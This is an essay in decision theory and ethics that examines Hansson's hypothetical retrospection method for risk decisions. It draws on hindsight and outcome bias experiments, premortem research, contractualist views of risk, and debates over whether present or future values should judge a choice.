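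Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, in which the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a bakery damaged by the flood was suing the city. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Of the 25 students at the hearing, 6 (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, 29 (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

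A city that followed the advice of most students at the hearing would therefore have lost its case before most students at the trial. Part of the difference may have come from the setting, since people at a trial are looking for someone to blame. The bridge was invented, so nobody knows the true chance of a flood. Kamin and Rachlinski also admit that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, if people tend to underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm.

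### From probability to blame

Kneer and Skoczeń studied how a bad result leads people to blame someone. In the first of their ten experiments, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other, torrential overnight rain floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

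People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had weaker reasons for expecting none. They also judged her more negligent and more blameworthy. The result affected blame mainly by changing what readers thought she had reason to believe. When Kneer and Skoczeń allowed for this and for perceived negligence, the result no longer had a significant effect on blame. Readers also wanted to punish the farmer more when people had died. Their estimates of probability and negligence explained only about a third of this effect, which was partly a response to the deaths themselves.

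That direct effect of the result is called *outcome bias*. It differs from hindsight bias because it can occur even when everybody agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated it by telling people the probabilities. In one case, a doctor decides to go ahead with a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. If the operation succeeds, it will relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave this one an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

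If the students accepted the 8 per cent figure, they could not have been inferring from the patient's death that the operation was riskier than the doctor had thought. To make sure that people accepted the odds, Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. The ratings still depended on who won. They even depended on the result of the option not chosen. People thought less of someone who had taken a sure $200 if the gamble he turned down would have paid $300.

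Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but had let it affect their own judgments. The sample of 20 was very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people and found larger effects, with a *d* between 0.77 and 1.1. Even among those who said that outcomes should not count, *d* was 0.64. One likely reason the effects were larger is that each person in the new study saw only one ending, whereas the original students saw both and often remembered their earlier answer.

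### When the disaster is only imaginary

In all of these studies, people believed the outcome had happened, either in reality or in the story. The factory owner who tries Hansson's method knows his fire is imaginary. If imagining it still affected him the way a reported outcome affected Fischhoff's students, the fire would seem more foreseeable than it was and he would overrate precautions.

Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened roughly doubled, on average, the odds they gave it. For an unlikely event, that nearly doubles the probability. If the owner first put the chance of fire at 0.04 per cent, he would end up at about 0.08 per cent. The alarm becomes the better use of his money at 0.05 per cent, so he would now think he could not defend doing without it. If he started at 1 per cent, the bias would do less harm, because he would end up at about 2 per cent and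 sprinklers would save more lives than machine guards only above 3.8 per cent. A distortion of this size therefore matters when two options are close.

The bias could also work in the other direction. After a quiet year, the owner may think the fire was less likely than it was, and the sprinklers more wasteful. If he overstates the danger when he imagines a fire and understates it when he imagines a quiet year, he may reject both a cheap option and an expensive one, although he could have defended either. In practice he would probably err towards caution, because someone looking for the viewpoint from which a choice is hardest to defend usually starts with the accident. Hansson's short version for risk managers mentions only the accident.

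Slovic and Fischhoff published the most relevant experiment on imagined outcomes in 1977. Researchers often hear that their findings were obvious, and the two wanted to know whether people would still think so without already knowing the findings. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), everyone read about the design of several scientific studies. One group then learned the results, while the other considered the same results only hypothetically. Those who had learned the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce them again. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with 608 people (*d* = 0.40), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

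This is fairly good news for Hansson, because a person using his method is like the group that only supposed the results. Supposing that something happened evidently distorts judgement less than being sure it did. But the comparison can't show that supposing is harmless, since every group had thought about the results.

Munnich and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which Anderson and others gave people data suggesting either that taking risks made firefighters better at their job or that it made them worse. People explained why this might be so, and then learned that the data were fake, but they still believed the conclusion they had explained. Someone who works out in detail how a fire could start in her building, and why nobody noticed the danger, is also explaining something she knows is invented. She may come away thinking a fire is more likely than her evidence suggests.

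### Safeguards

Resolving to ignore the outcome does not seem to be enough. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which researchers urged people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or warned them about the bias, and none of this worked.

A more promising precaution is to write down the probabilities before imagining any branch. Kneer and Skoczeń tested something similar by having people estimate the probability of harm before they learned the outcome, which reduced the outcome's effect but did not remove it. Having an expert state what the probability had been worked better, since readers then had less room to revise it. The factory owner can do the same by getting a figure from his insurers in advance and using it in every branch. His defences must be consistent with each other, and the figure gives him something definite to check them against. If he wrote down 0.04 per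 cent but argues after the imaginary fire that anyone could have seen it coming, he has to say what he knew that would justify a higher number.

Written probabilities offer much less protection against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students could see the 8 per cent figure and still thought worse of the doctor when the patient died.

People can also try to imagine the opposite outcome. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some of those who had learned a study's result to explain how it could have come out the other way, which reduced hindsight bias. In the drawbridge experiment, however, the judge told one group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56 per cent held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not hear this advice. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may not have actively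 followed it, whereas people in the successful studies had to state reasons for other outcomes or list the facts that supported them.

It also helps to keep the list short. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 study of the Gurkha war in which people who gave two thoughts about a different result came to see it as more likely. Those who had to give ten found this difficult and came to see it as less likely. In two experiments of their own, Munnich and colleagues had everyone explain an alternative result and found little hindsight bias. They suspect that this task removed the bias, but they couldn't test the idea without a group that skipped the task.

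Looking back from the good branches as well may be the most useful safeguard, because it works against both biases. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the outcome mattered much less when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky version of a story. They also report Kneer and Machery's finding, in *No luck for moral luck*, that the great majority of people judge two equally careful drivers the same when they see them side by side, even though one has killed a child. This counts against Nagel's assumption that people blame the unlucky driver more even when they compare the two directly. The comparison does not help everyone, since Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings, well separated in the questionnaire, and still rated the successful decision higher in 44 per cent of pairs.

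Hansson already lets the decision-maker appeal to the other branches, but after an hour of picturing the fire, she might consider them only briefly. It would be safer to describe the year without a fire in the same detail, judge the decision from that branch too, and ask whether any difference between the two judgments comes from something she knew when she chose.

### What an accident can prove

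Hansson seems to loosen the constraint when he says that if an accident happens that people thought very improbable, this is a reason to reconsider whether they were justified in thinking so. He is right about real accidents. Suppose the owner is 90 per cent sure that the insurers' figure of 0.04 per cent applies to his building, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 1 per cent. The probability that the insurers are right and there is a fire is 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.00036, and the probability that they are wrong and there is a fire is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After a fire, he should therefore be about 74 per cent sure that they were wrong (0.001 ÷ 0.00136).

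Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be reasonable learning from the outcome. Fischhoff acknowledged this possibility but doubted that it explained his results. Baron and Hershey likewise accept that an outsider can learn something from a bad result about what the decision-maker knew, which is why governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into successes.

But an estimate can be wrong and still be justified. The owner whose electrician could not have found the fault believed something false about his building, but he had good grounds for believing it. The fire gives investigators a reason to re-examine those grounds, and they may discover a warning that he ignored. If they find none, the fire alone does not show that he chose badly.

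Imagining a fire gives the owner no evidence about the risk, since he can imagine one in even the safest building. It can only remind him of doubts he already had, and he should include those doubts in his estimate from the start. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the insurers' figure of 0.04 per cent is wrong, his own probability of a fire is 0.00036 + 0.001 = 0.00136, or about 0.14 per cent. This is well above the break-even point of 0.05 per cent, so he should buy the alarm even though he thinks the insurers are probably right.

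## Whether looking back adds anything

The information constraint keeps the imagined outcome out of the judgement, so a critic can ask why anyone should bother to imagine it. The objection goes like this:

1. Whether a choice is defensible depends on the options the decision-maker had, what she was justified in believing when she chose, and the moral values she holds while deliberating.
2. She has all of these before the branches divide, so they are the same at every viewpoint.
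3. From any viewpoint she may appeal to all the other branches, so the same arguments are available to her everywhere.
4. The same arguments, judged by the same values, support the same verdict.
5. She could therefore reach that verdict today, without imagining any viewpoint at all.

Hansson writes f(a, v) for the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, where 0 means no violation. An option is hardest to defend from the viewpoint where f(a, v) is largest. But if the objection is right, f(a, v) is the same for every *v*, so no viewpoint makes the option harder to defend than any other. If the verdicts do differ, they must have been influenced by what happened after the choice, since nothing else varies between the branches, and Hansson tells the decision-maker to leave that out.

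The factory owner example shows the difficulty. Buying sprinklers seemed easy to defend after a fire, and hard to defend after a year without one in which an unguarded machine killed someone. But the case for buying machine guards instead was equally strong whether or not there was a fire. If buying sprinklers was indefensible, it was indefensible even if there was a fire and the survivors were grateful.

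Hansson himself expects verdicts to differ. He says that when a serious accident happens that people had thought very improbable, they are almost sure to learn something from it and can rarely say they had done enough. The precautions that would have satisfied them may be too expensive to accept in the more likely branches, where no accident happens. This is one reason he thinks that sometimes no option will pass.

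But if people learn a lesson only from the accident, they did not know it when they chose. If Hansson keeps to his constraint that a choice be judged by what was known when it was made, an option that cannot be defended after the accident cannot be defended in the branches without an accident either. There may still be dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but each option would be wrong from every viewpoint.

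### What imagined hindsight changes

Hansson anticipates part of this objection, asking why anyone should bother to travel mentally forwards and backwards in time. He answers that the realism of hindsight "adds seriousness and concreteness" to moral reflection and can therefore change its result. He compares this to the effect of considering a decision from the perspective of other people it concerns.

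This claim is about psychology and is compatible with most of the objection. The correct verdict may be the same from every viewpoint, even though a person is more likely to reach it from some than from others. Adding up a long bill from the bottom as well as from the top doesn't change the correct total, but it may reveal a mistake. Similarly, the owner may not think of the machine guards until he imagines the quiet year. On this view, he is most likely to notice what was already wrong with an option from the viewpoint where it is "hardest to defend". If he reaches different verdicts on the same option from two viewpoints, at least one of them is mistaken and he has to find out which.

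The claim that people notice more when they imagine looking back usually rests on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington of what they called *prospective hindsight*. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter, people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The psychologist Gary Klein later wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to identify reasons *correctly* by 30 per cent, but the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

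The 30 per cent is the difference between treating an event as certain and treating it as possible, so it is not evidence that imagining a later point in time helps. A person can also treat a future event as certain, as the owner would if he supposed that his building will definitely burn down next March and asked why, without pretending that it is already April. The study therefore gives some support to the part of Hansson's method that involves supposing a branch has come about, but not to looking back on it.

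Klein turned the idea into the *premortem*, an exercise for teams about to start a project. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention, and the team uses the combined list to improve the plan. In one military project, a member who had kept quiet until then said that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to bring it up.

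Experiments suggest that looking back from an imagined failure makes people less confident in a plan. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. The researchers attributed the larger drop to treating the failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

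In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) came closer to testing the shift in time. They gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university, under which everybody had five days to change their password or lose access to the network. One group imagined a future in which the plan had failed completely, another imagined one in which it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others (*d* = 0.81), while those who imagined success did not differ from the control group. Imagining the future does not seem to have lowered confidence by itself, since the success group did that too. But with only about 18 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

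Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if that confidence was too high. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop tested the quality of people's ideas. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting dangers that had been missed in the real project behind the exercise.

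This is the best evidence for Hansson's reply, although part of the benefit may be social. Gallop thinks a premortem makes it safe for colleagues to criticise each other, which doesn't help someone deliberating alone. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but they did not report the quality of the students' ideas.

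Other evidence is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing also blamed failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did no more than anyone else to improve their results.

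This is a serious worry for hypothetical retrospection, because someone who has to defend a choice has a motive to find such causes. Hansson observes that after real accidents, companies commonly either admit that they should have done more or say somebody else was responsible. An owner who imagines a fire may likewise blame the electrician. Hansson partly guards against this by insisting that options be compared, since the owner must still explain why there was no alarm, whoever caused the fire.

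All these participants were explaining successes and failures, whereas Hansson wants people to judge whether a choice was morally defensible. When he proposed his method, he had no data from people using it. The experiments did not test whether people who notice more of what could go wrong also make better moral judgements, though it is plausible that they do.

### What the injured person could object to

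Hansson also replies that a branch contains particular people. In an expected utility calculation, the owner's alarm leaves 0.01 expected deaths. In the branch with a fire, one worker has died and a family wants to know why. Hansson says moral deliberation is then based on "the full story", including who exposed whom to the danger and who gained from it.

The critic will answer that the owner knew all this before he imagined anything. But philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a person's objection to a risk, and on one view, thinking about the person who ends up injured can change the verdict without using any knowledge of the outcome.

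The disagreement is among followers of T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, so a thousand people's mild headaches cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. Rejecting a principle because it burdens you is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

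Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains how contractualists apply this to risk. *Ex ante* contractualists weigh each person's objection by her prospects before anything has happened, so they multiply a possible harm by its probability. *Ex post* contractualists weigh it by the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer, and do not discount that harm just because nobody yet knows who will suffer it. Scanlon first defended the *ex post* view and later moved to the *ex ante* one.

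Suikkanen illustrates the difference with a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove it, but you will get pneumonia if you go out in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of a harm of size 10, so each has an objection of strength 0.1 against your 1, and you may stay in bed. On the ex post view, the victim's objection has strength 10 against your 1, so you have to go. Most people would probably say you should go.

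The ex post view does worse in a case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise protects them completely. With the second, about a thousand children can be expected to die, and each of them would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore seems to require the first vaccine, even though the second gives every child better prospects. But the ex ante view has trouble with a rule that selects a few people at random for painful medical experiments without their consent. If the research helps everybody enough, the rule improves each person's prospects, so nobody can object to it in advance.

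Like the ex post view, hypothetical retrospection makes the decision-maker face the person who was hurt and the full extent of the injury. But Hansson lets the decision-maker answer by appealing to the other branches, which brings ex ante considerations back in. Officials who chose the second vaccine can tell a dead child's parents that it gave their child, like every other, a very good chance of a healthy life. An ex ante contractualist finds this answer sufficient, while a strict ex post contractualist cannot accept it. Hansson treats it as one argument among others. He also gives weight to the number of people harmed, as when he cites the hundred extra deaths from making seat belts optional, which neither kind of contractualist would do in that form.

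The most similar view is probably Suikkanen's own compromise. He keeps the ex post perspective but lets people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risks they had to live with, so people who escaped injury can also have a complaint. Erman and Möller describe a similar argument by Rahul Kumar about a community that adopts an energy policy that might cause a disaster centuries later. Kumar thinks the community wrongs the people living at that later time even if the disaster never happens.

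The ex post view respects the information constraint. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that it takes the perspective after the *expected* outcome, whatever actually happens. In the mine case, staying in bed has a hundred possible branches, one for each labourer who might be the victim. In every branch you would have to answer a badly injured person, and the verdict is the same. Imagining any of these branches makes it obvious that somebody will be hurt. A critic could work this out without imagining anything, but someone who considers only each labourer's separate 1 per cent risk could easily overlook it.

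Imagining facing the victim can also reveal an overlooked option. Endörfer discusses an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from them, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries are expected. Banning air travel seems excessive, but the airlines could promise to compensate the victims. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can justify only compensation discounted by the improbability of the injury. If fair compensation for an arm were a million euros, the discounted sum would be one euro. An airline executive who imagines offering the farmer one euro will see that it is too little and that she needs a better plan.

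This reply is less useful when there may be no victim. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable, and an ex post objection has its full weight, when each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it. He equates this with a probability near one that somebody will be harmed, but that probability can be much lower. Suppose 2,500 factory owners do without alarms and each building independently has a 1 in 2,500 chance of fire. The expected number of fires is one, but the probability of at least one is only about 63 per cent. A single owner is far below either threshold, so even an ex post contractualist might let him discount his workers' objections. A regulator deciding whether all 2,500 owners must install alarms would find it much harder to discount them, although each worker faces the same risk.

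## Whose values judge when values change

A person's moral values may change between her choice and the later time from which she imagines looking back on it. Under Hansson's present-values rule, she judges the choice by the moral values she holds while deliberating, not by those she expects to acquire. His reason is that only her present values bind her when she chooses, so expecting to adopt a value later gives her no reason to act on it now.

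She therefore has to work out what she would think later if her values had stayed the same. Hansson doubts that this makes the method harder to use, because people already find it difficult to reason from values they don't hold.

Andreoletti and colleagues state the rule slightly differently, in terms of the values held when the action took place. Hansson refers to the time of deliberation and notes that the two normally coincide. They can differ when somebody plans far ahead. Derek Parfit describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons*, which *Parfit and the Russians* quotes. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise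 to refuse if he changes his mind.

He is right to sign under the present-values rule. But suppose he does lose his ideals and wonders, ten years later, whether to ask his wife to break her promise. He is now deliberating again, so the rule applies to the values he has by then, and he may well conclude that he should ask. Hansson complained that expected utility is not a stable strategy, because people abandon it after an accident. His own rule helps people stand by a decision after a bad outcome, but not after their values change.

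### Values and preferences

Hansson treats personal preferences differently from moral values, though he admits that the line between them is not always clear. He thinks it is often reasonable to take expected changes in preferences into account. For example, someone who enjoys nightclubs now but expects to want quiet at fifty can sensibly avoid buying a flat above one.

In a harder case, a man is buying a house abroad and wants a room in it for his elderly mother. He enjoys her company and thinks he owes her the room. In the country he is moving to, most old people live in care homes. He expects that in ten years he will want more privacy and feel less duty to look after her. The first change is in his preferences and the second is in his values, but he may not be able to tell them apart, because "My privacy matters more to me than having her here" could describe either.

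He can separate what he will enjoy or suffer later from how much it should count. His future irritation will be real, so he should include it when he imagines that branch, just as he would include a bad back. But he should weigh it against his mother's claim by his present values. He might then buy a house with a separate entrance for her, but not a house that has no room for her. Read this way, Hansson's exception fits his rule quite well, because expected preferences are facts about the future and present values determine how much they matter.

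### The later self as judge

Rawls wanted people to act so that they would never need to blame themselves. Williams objected that the choice partly shapes the person who might later do the blaming. In his essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he compares Rawls's idea of a life to a rectangle that the planner must fill in as well as possible. To compare two ways of filling it, she needs preferences to judge them by. If she judges each life by what she would want while living it, the standard changes from one life to the other. If she judges both by what she wants now, the standard is fixed but may not be relevant. Utilitarians assume a common currency of satisfaction that would let her compare the two lives neutrally, but Williams sees no reason to think there is one. He concludes that a person deliberates "from here" and will assess her choice "from there", and she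 can't be sure in advance what her later standpoint will be.

Hansson in effect accepts a fixed standard that might not be relevant. This is a problem for someone planning her own life, since what a woman wants at twenty may be a poor guide to whether she will like being a surgeon at fifty. It matters less for the factory owner, because his belief that he should not endanger his workers is relevant to the fire alarm whatever he comes to care about later.

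Charles Larmore made a related objection in "The Idea of a Life Plan" (1999), which Hansson cites under the misspelt name "Ladmore". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Once in a Lifetime* (2019) explains his argument that people learn what is good for them by living, so nobody can take a timeless view of her whole life in advance. Hansson takes from Larmore the point that no decision is immune to regret, because the later self judges by changed preferences. Larmore goes further and thinks that a person who discovers she missed something valuable by being careful may rightly reproach herself for her prudence.

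Mintoff (2009) accepts that she may wish she had acted on impulse, but denies that she should reproach herself. People have to decide with whatever skill they have, and careful thought leads to good decisions more often than impulse does. This seems right, and it extends the distinction between outcome regret and decision regret from facts to values. She wishes she had known how good the other life would be, but she didn't know it when she decided.

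Mintoff adds that people in a stable society can learn about a way of life from others who have tried it, since many patterns, such as raising a family, are familiar there. But he thinks there is little place for long-term planning when social roles change rapidly and values fragment, so his reply is least reliable in those conditions.

### Being glad afterwards

Even if the later self should not be the judge, her opinion might be useful evidence. People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is good reasoning. One evening she was choosing between the cinema and working on her paper. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should.

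Parents of a deaf baby could reason in the same way against a cochlear implant, a device that would allow him to hear and learn speech. Without it, he will probably grow up happy, with a character and friendships shaped by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes deafness limits a person's life in ways that its benefits do not outweigh. Many deaf people reject that belief. But even for them, the prediction that the parents will be glad cannot decide the question, because the parents would also be glad if they chose the implant.

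Harman considers a principle that might justify this kind of reasoning, *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, a person should prefer now whatever she expects she will reasonably prefer in the future, provided she won't be in a worse position to know or evaluate things by then. Harman rejects it because what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. The parents do not yet love the deaf adult their baby may become, so they do not yet have the reason that will later make them glad.

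She finds a similar principle for beliefs more plausible. The truth about a past event does not change, so people can treat their better-informed later selves as experts. The case for Hansson's rule therefore depends largely on whether moral values are more like beliefs or more like attachments. If there are moral truths that people can learn, those who expect to understand them better later should give their later opinions some weight now, and Hansson's rule looks too strict. If moral values are commitments that resemble love, people have much less reason to defer to their later selves, and the rule is easier to defend. Hansson doesn't settle which view is right.

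Harman concludes that future gladness about a choice is usually a reason to think the choice is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug makes a person happy with terrible choices. It may rest on misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly thinks he has made an important discovery. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

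Choosing the option one would be *most* glad of does not solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Yet she would be more glad to have had the fifth child than to have decided against it, because people rarely feel as strongly about prudence as about their children.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different difficulty. A person cannot know what some experiences are like until she has had them, and they may also change what she cares about. Paul argues that becoming a parent is such an experience, so a woman can't decide rationally whether to have a child in the usual way, by imagining how each outcome would be for her. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. She argues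 that even if it were, a woman could rely on what other people told her about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

Paul's difficulty is less serious for hypothetical retrospection than for private choices. A couple who want to adopt may not know what being parents will feel like, but they can find out whether they could give a child a safe home, which is most of what they would have to defend afterwards.

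### Three rules for the young Russian

The Russian could judge his decision by his present values, by his later values, or by both, in which case an option passes only if he would approve of it now and later. The results depend on why his ideals fade. They might fade whatever he does, or only if he keeps the land, because years of living on rents persuade him that he deserves them.

| Rule | Ideals fade whatever he does | Ideals fade only if he keeps the land |
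|---|---|---|
| Present values | Sign | Sign |
| Later values | Do not sign | Either |
| Both must approve | Neither | Sign |

Judging by later values works worst. If the man's ideals are bound to fade, he must defer to a later self whose opinions he now considers corrupt. If they fade only when he keeps the land, he would approve of whichever option he chose, because keeping the land would turn him into someone who thinks he was right to keep it. By the same rule, an employer could justify neglecting his workers' safety by first taking a drug that stopped him caring about it.

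Requiring approval at both times prevents this, because the young man must approve before anything has changed him. Lenman's *The Politics of the Self* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held a similar ideal and described consistency as "the non-acceptance now of what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to". But requiring approval at both times also gives the corrupted landowner a veto. If the Russian's ideals are bound to fade, neither option would be approved at both times. He might find a compromise he could tolerate at both times, such as giving away half the land, but then some peasants would go without land to satisfy a man he doesn't respect.

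A weaker requirement would protect the later self without letting him decide. The chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes a duty to preserve the conditions one's future self will need to act on any principles at all. The Russian could meet this duty by keeping enough to live on. But the chapter also proposes that future selves have a claim to pursue their own principles, and the Russian may violate that claim by making his gift so hard to revoke.

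Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, combine them and choose the option with the highest expected total. Suppose the young Russian gives a score of 100 to giving away all the land, 50 to giving away half and 0 to giving away none. The landowner he will become would score them 0, 70 and 100. If both selves have equal weight, the averages are 50, 60 and 50, so he should give away half. If the young man has more than about 58 per cent of the weight, he should give away everything.

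This is a reasonable way to think about a career, where each self will live with part of the result. It is less suitable for the Russian, because his gift matters mainly to the peasants. It also needs a common scale for the two selves' scores, and Williams doubted that such a scale exists. Someone using it also has to decide how much weight to give a future self whom the option would create.

The present-values rule gives the right answer in both versions of the story, but partly because the young man's ideals are attractive. If he were instead a harsh landlord who planned to evict his tenants but expected to become kinder once he had lived among them, the rule would support signing a document that made the evictions irrevocable. It does not distinguish a change for the better from a change for the worse.

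A predicted change in values can count as evidence if it would come from learning, though the decision-maker still uses his present values to decide what to do with that evidence. The landlord expects to soften because he will learn how his tenants live and what eviction does to them. He therefore already has reason to think he is missing something, and reasonable inquiry requires him to visit them before he signs. The socialist, however, expects comfort to make him selfish without teaching him anything about the peasants. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, takes a similar view of reasons in general, that future ones sometimes, but not always, have authority now. Hansson's rule is compatible with this, but it won't stop a landlord who still doesn't care after visiting every tenant.

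### When a technology changes morals

A technology can change the values by which people later judge it, which philosophers call *technomoral change*. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) discusses the contraceptive pill, which American regulators first approved in 1960. The pill is said to have helped shift public discussion of sexual morality from chastity and fidelity towards privacy and reproductive autonomy. Someone in 1960 who valued chastity and foresaw this shift could have cited it as a reason to ban the pill, but twenty years later many people would have counted it among the pill's benefits.

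Frank, Hermann and colleagues write that scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions, though existing research suggests that this role may be considerable.

A society's present values are also hard to identify, because different groups hold different ones. Nickel and colleagues found that the pill raised different questions for different people. Some doctors welcomed it, while others argued that it wasn't a medical treatment because women took it for social reasons. Many Catholics became more accepting of contraception in the 1960s, but those with more authority in the Church often did not. A history of coercion gave Black American women reason to distrust birth control programmes, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. An official who asks what "society" could defend afterwards will miss these differences.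 She would do better to look back from each group's position in turn, starting with those who would bear the risks.

But she may not be able to foresee all the questions. In the three cases that Nickel and colleagues studied, the first recorded moral uncertainty came well after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years later. One case concerns the definition of death. From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain showed no activity, and doctors did not know how to treat such patients. In 1957, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that defining death was a matter for doctors. A Harvard committee published criteria for brain death in 1968, and doctors soon largely accepted them.

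People still believed that surgeons should remove a donor's organs only after death, but some patients whom doctors would earlier have regarded as alive now counted as dead. Someone judging by the older definition would have said that a surgeon who took such a patient's heart had killed the patient. Critics have argued that the committee was too concerned with the need for organs, and some of its members did want criteria that would not impede transplantation. If that had been the committee's only reason, the wish to transplant organs would have produced the very definition that made the transplants acceptable. But the committee was also answering a question that doctors had faced for more than a decade, even when nobody needed an organ.

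Nickel and colleagues call this kind of search for new values and concepts *moral inquiry*, which they think requires a discussion in which agreement remains possible. They suggest that social media may disrupt morals by bypassing this inquiry, because people split into groups that argue with each other without sharing a discussion. Later approval of a technology is better evidence if people reached it through inquiry than if they merely got used to the technology. That approval is very weak evidence if the technology has made people worse at discussing it.

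### Whether present values deserve trust

Many people in the past confidently defended practices that almost everyone now condemns, such as slavery, so some of the present generation's values are probably mistaken too. This is a serious problem for the present-values rule, because a slave-owner in 1780 could have followed Hansson's method faithfully and found that in every branch he could defend buying another slave.

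The history of moral error gives a decision-maker reason to doubt her values, and those doubts are part of what she can base her decision on today. But it doesn't show which present values are wrong. It also doesn't show that people should judge by later values, since values can get worse as well as better, and nobody knows what people will think in 2150.

One way to include moral doubts is to treat them like doubts about facts. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, asks whether uncertainty about which moral theory is right should affect decisions about imposing risks. He considers a popular procedure, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, in which one scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by one's confidence in the theories, and chooses the option with the highest total. For example, suppose an official is 80 per cent confident that a chemical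 plant is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its harms, and 20 per cent confident that it is wrong without the neighbours' consent. She scores building it at +10 under the first theory and −60 under the second, and not building it at 0 under both. The total for building is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, which is below 0, so under this procedure she should not build the plant, even though she thinks it is probably acceptable.

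These numbers are invented, and a real official would struggle to put two moral theories on one scale, but hypothetical retrospection doesn't require her to. She can imagine meeting the neighbours after a leak and ask whether she took her doubts about consent seriously enough. If she thought there was a one-in-five chance that she was wronging them and never asked their opinion, she will find that hard to defend.

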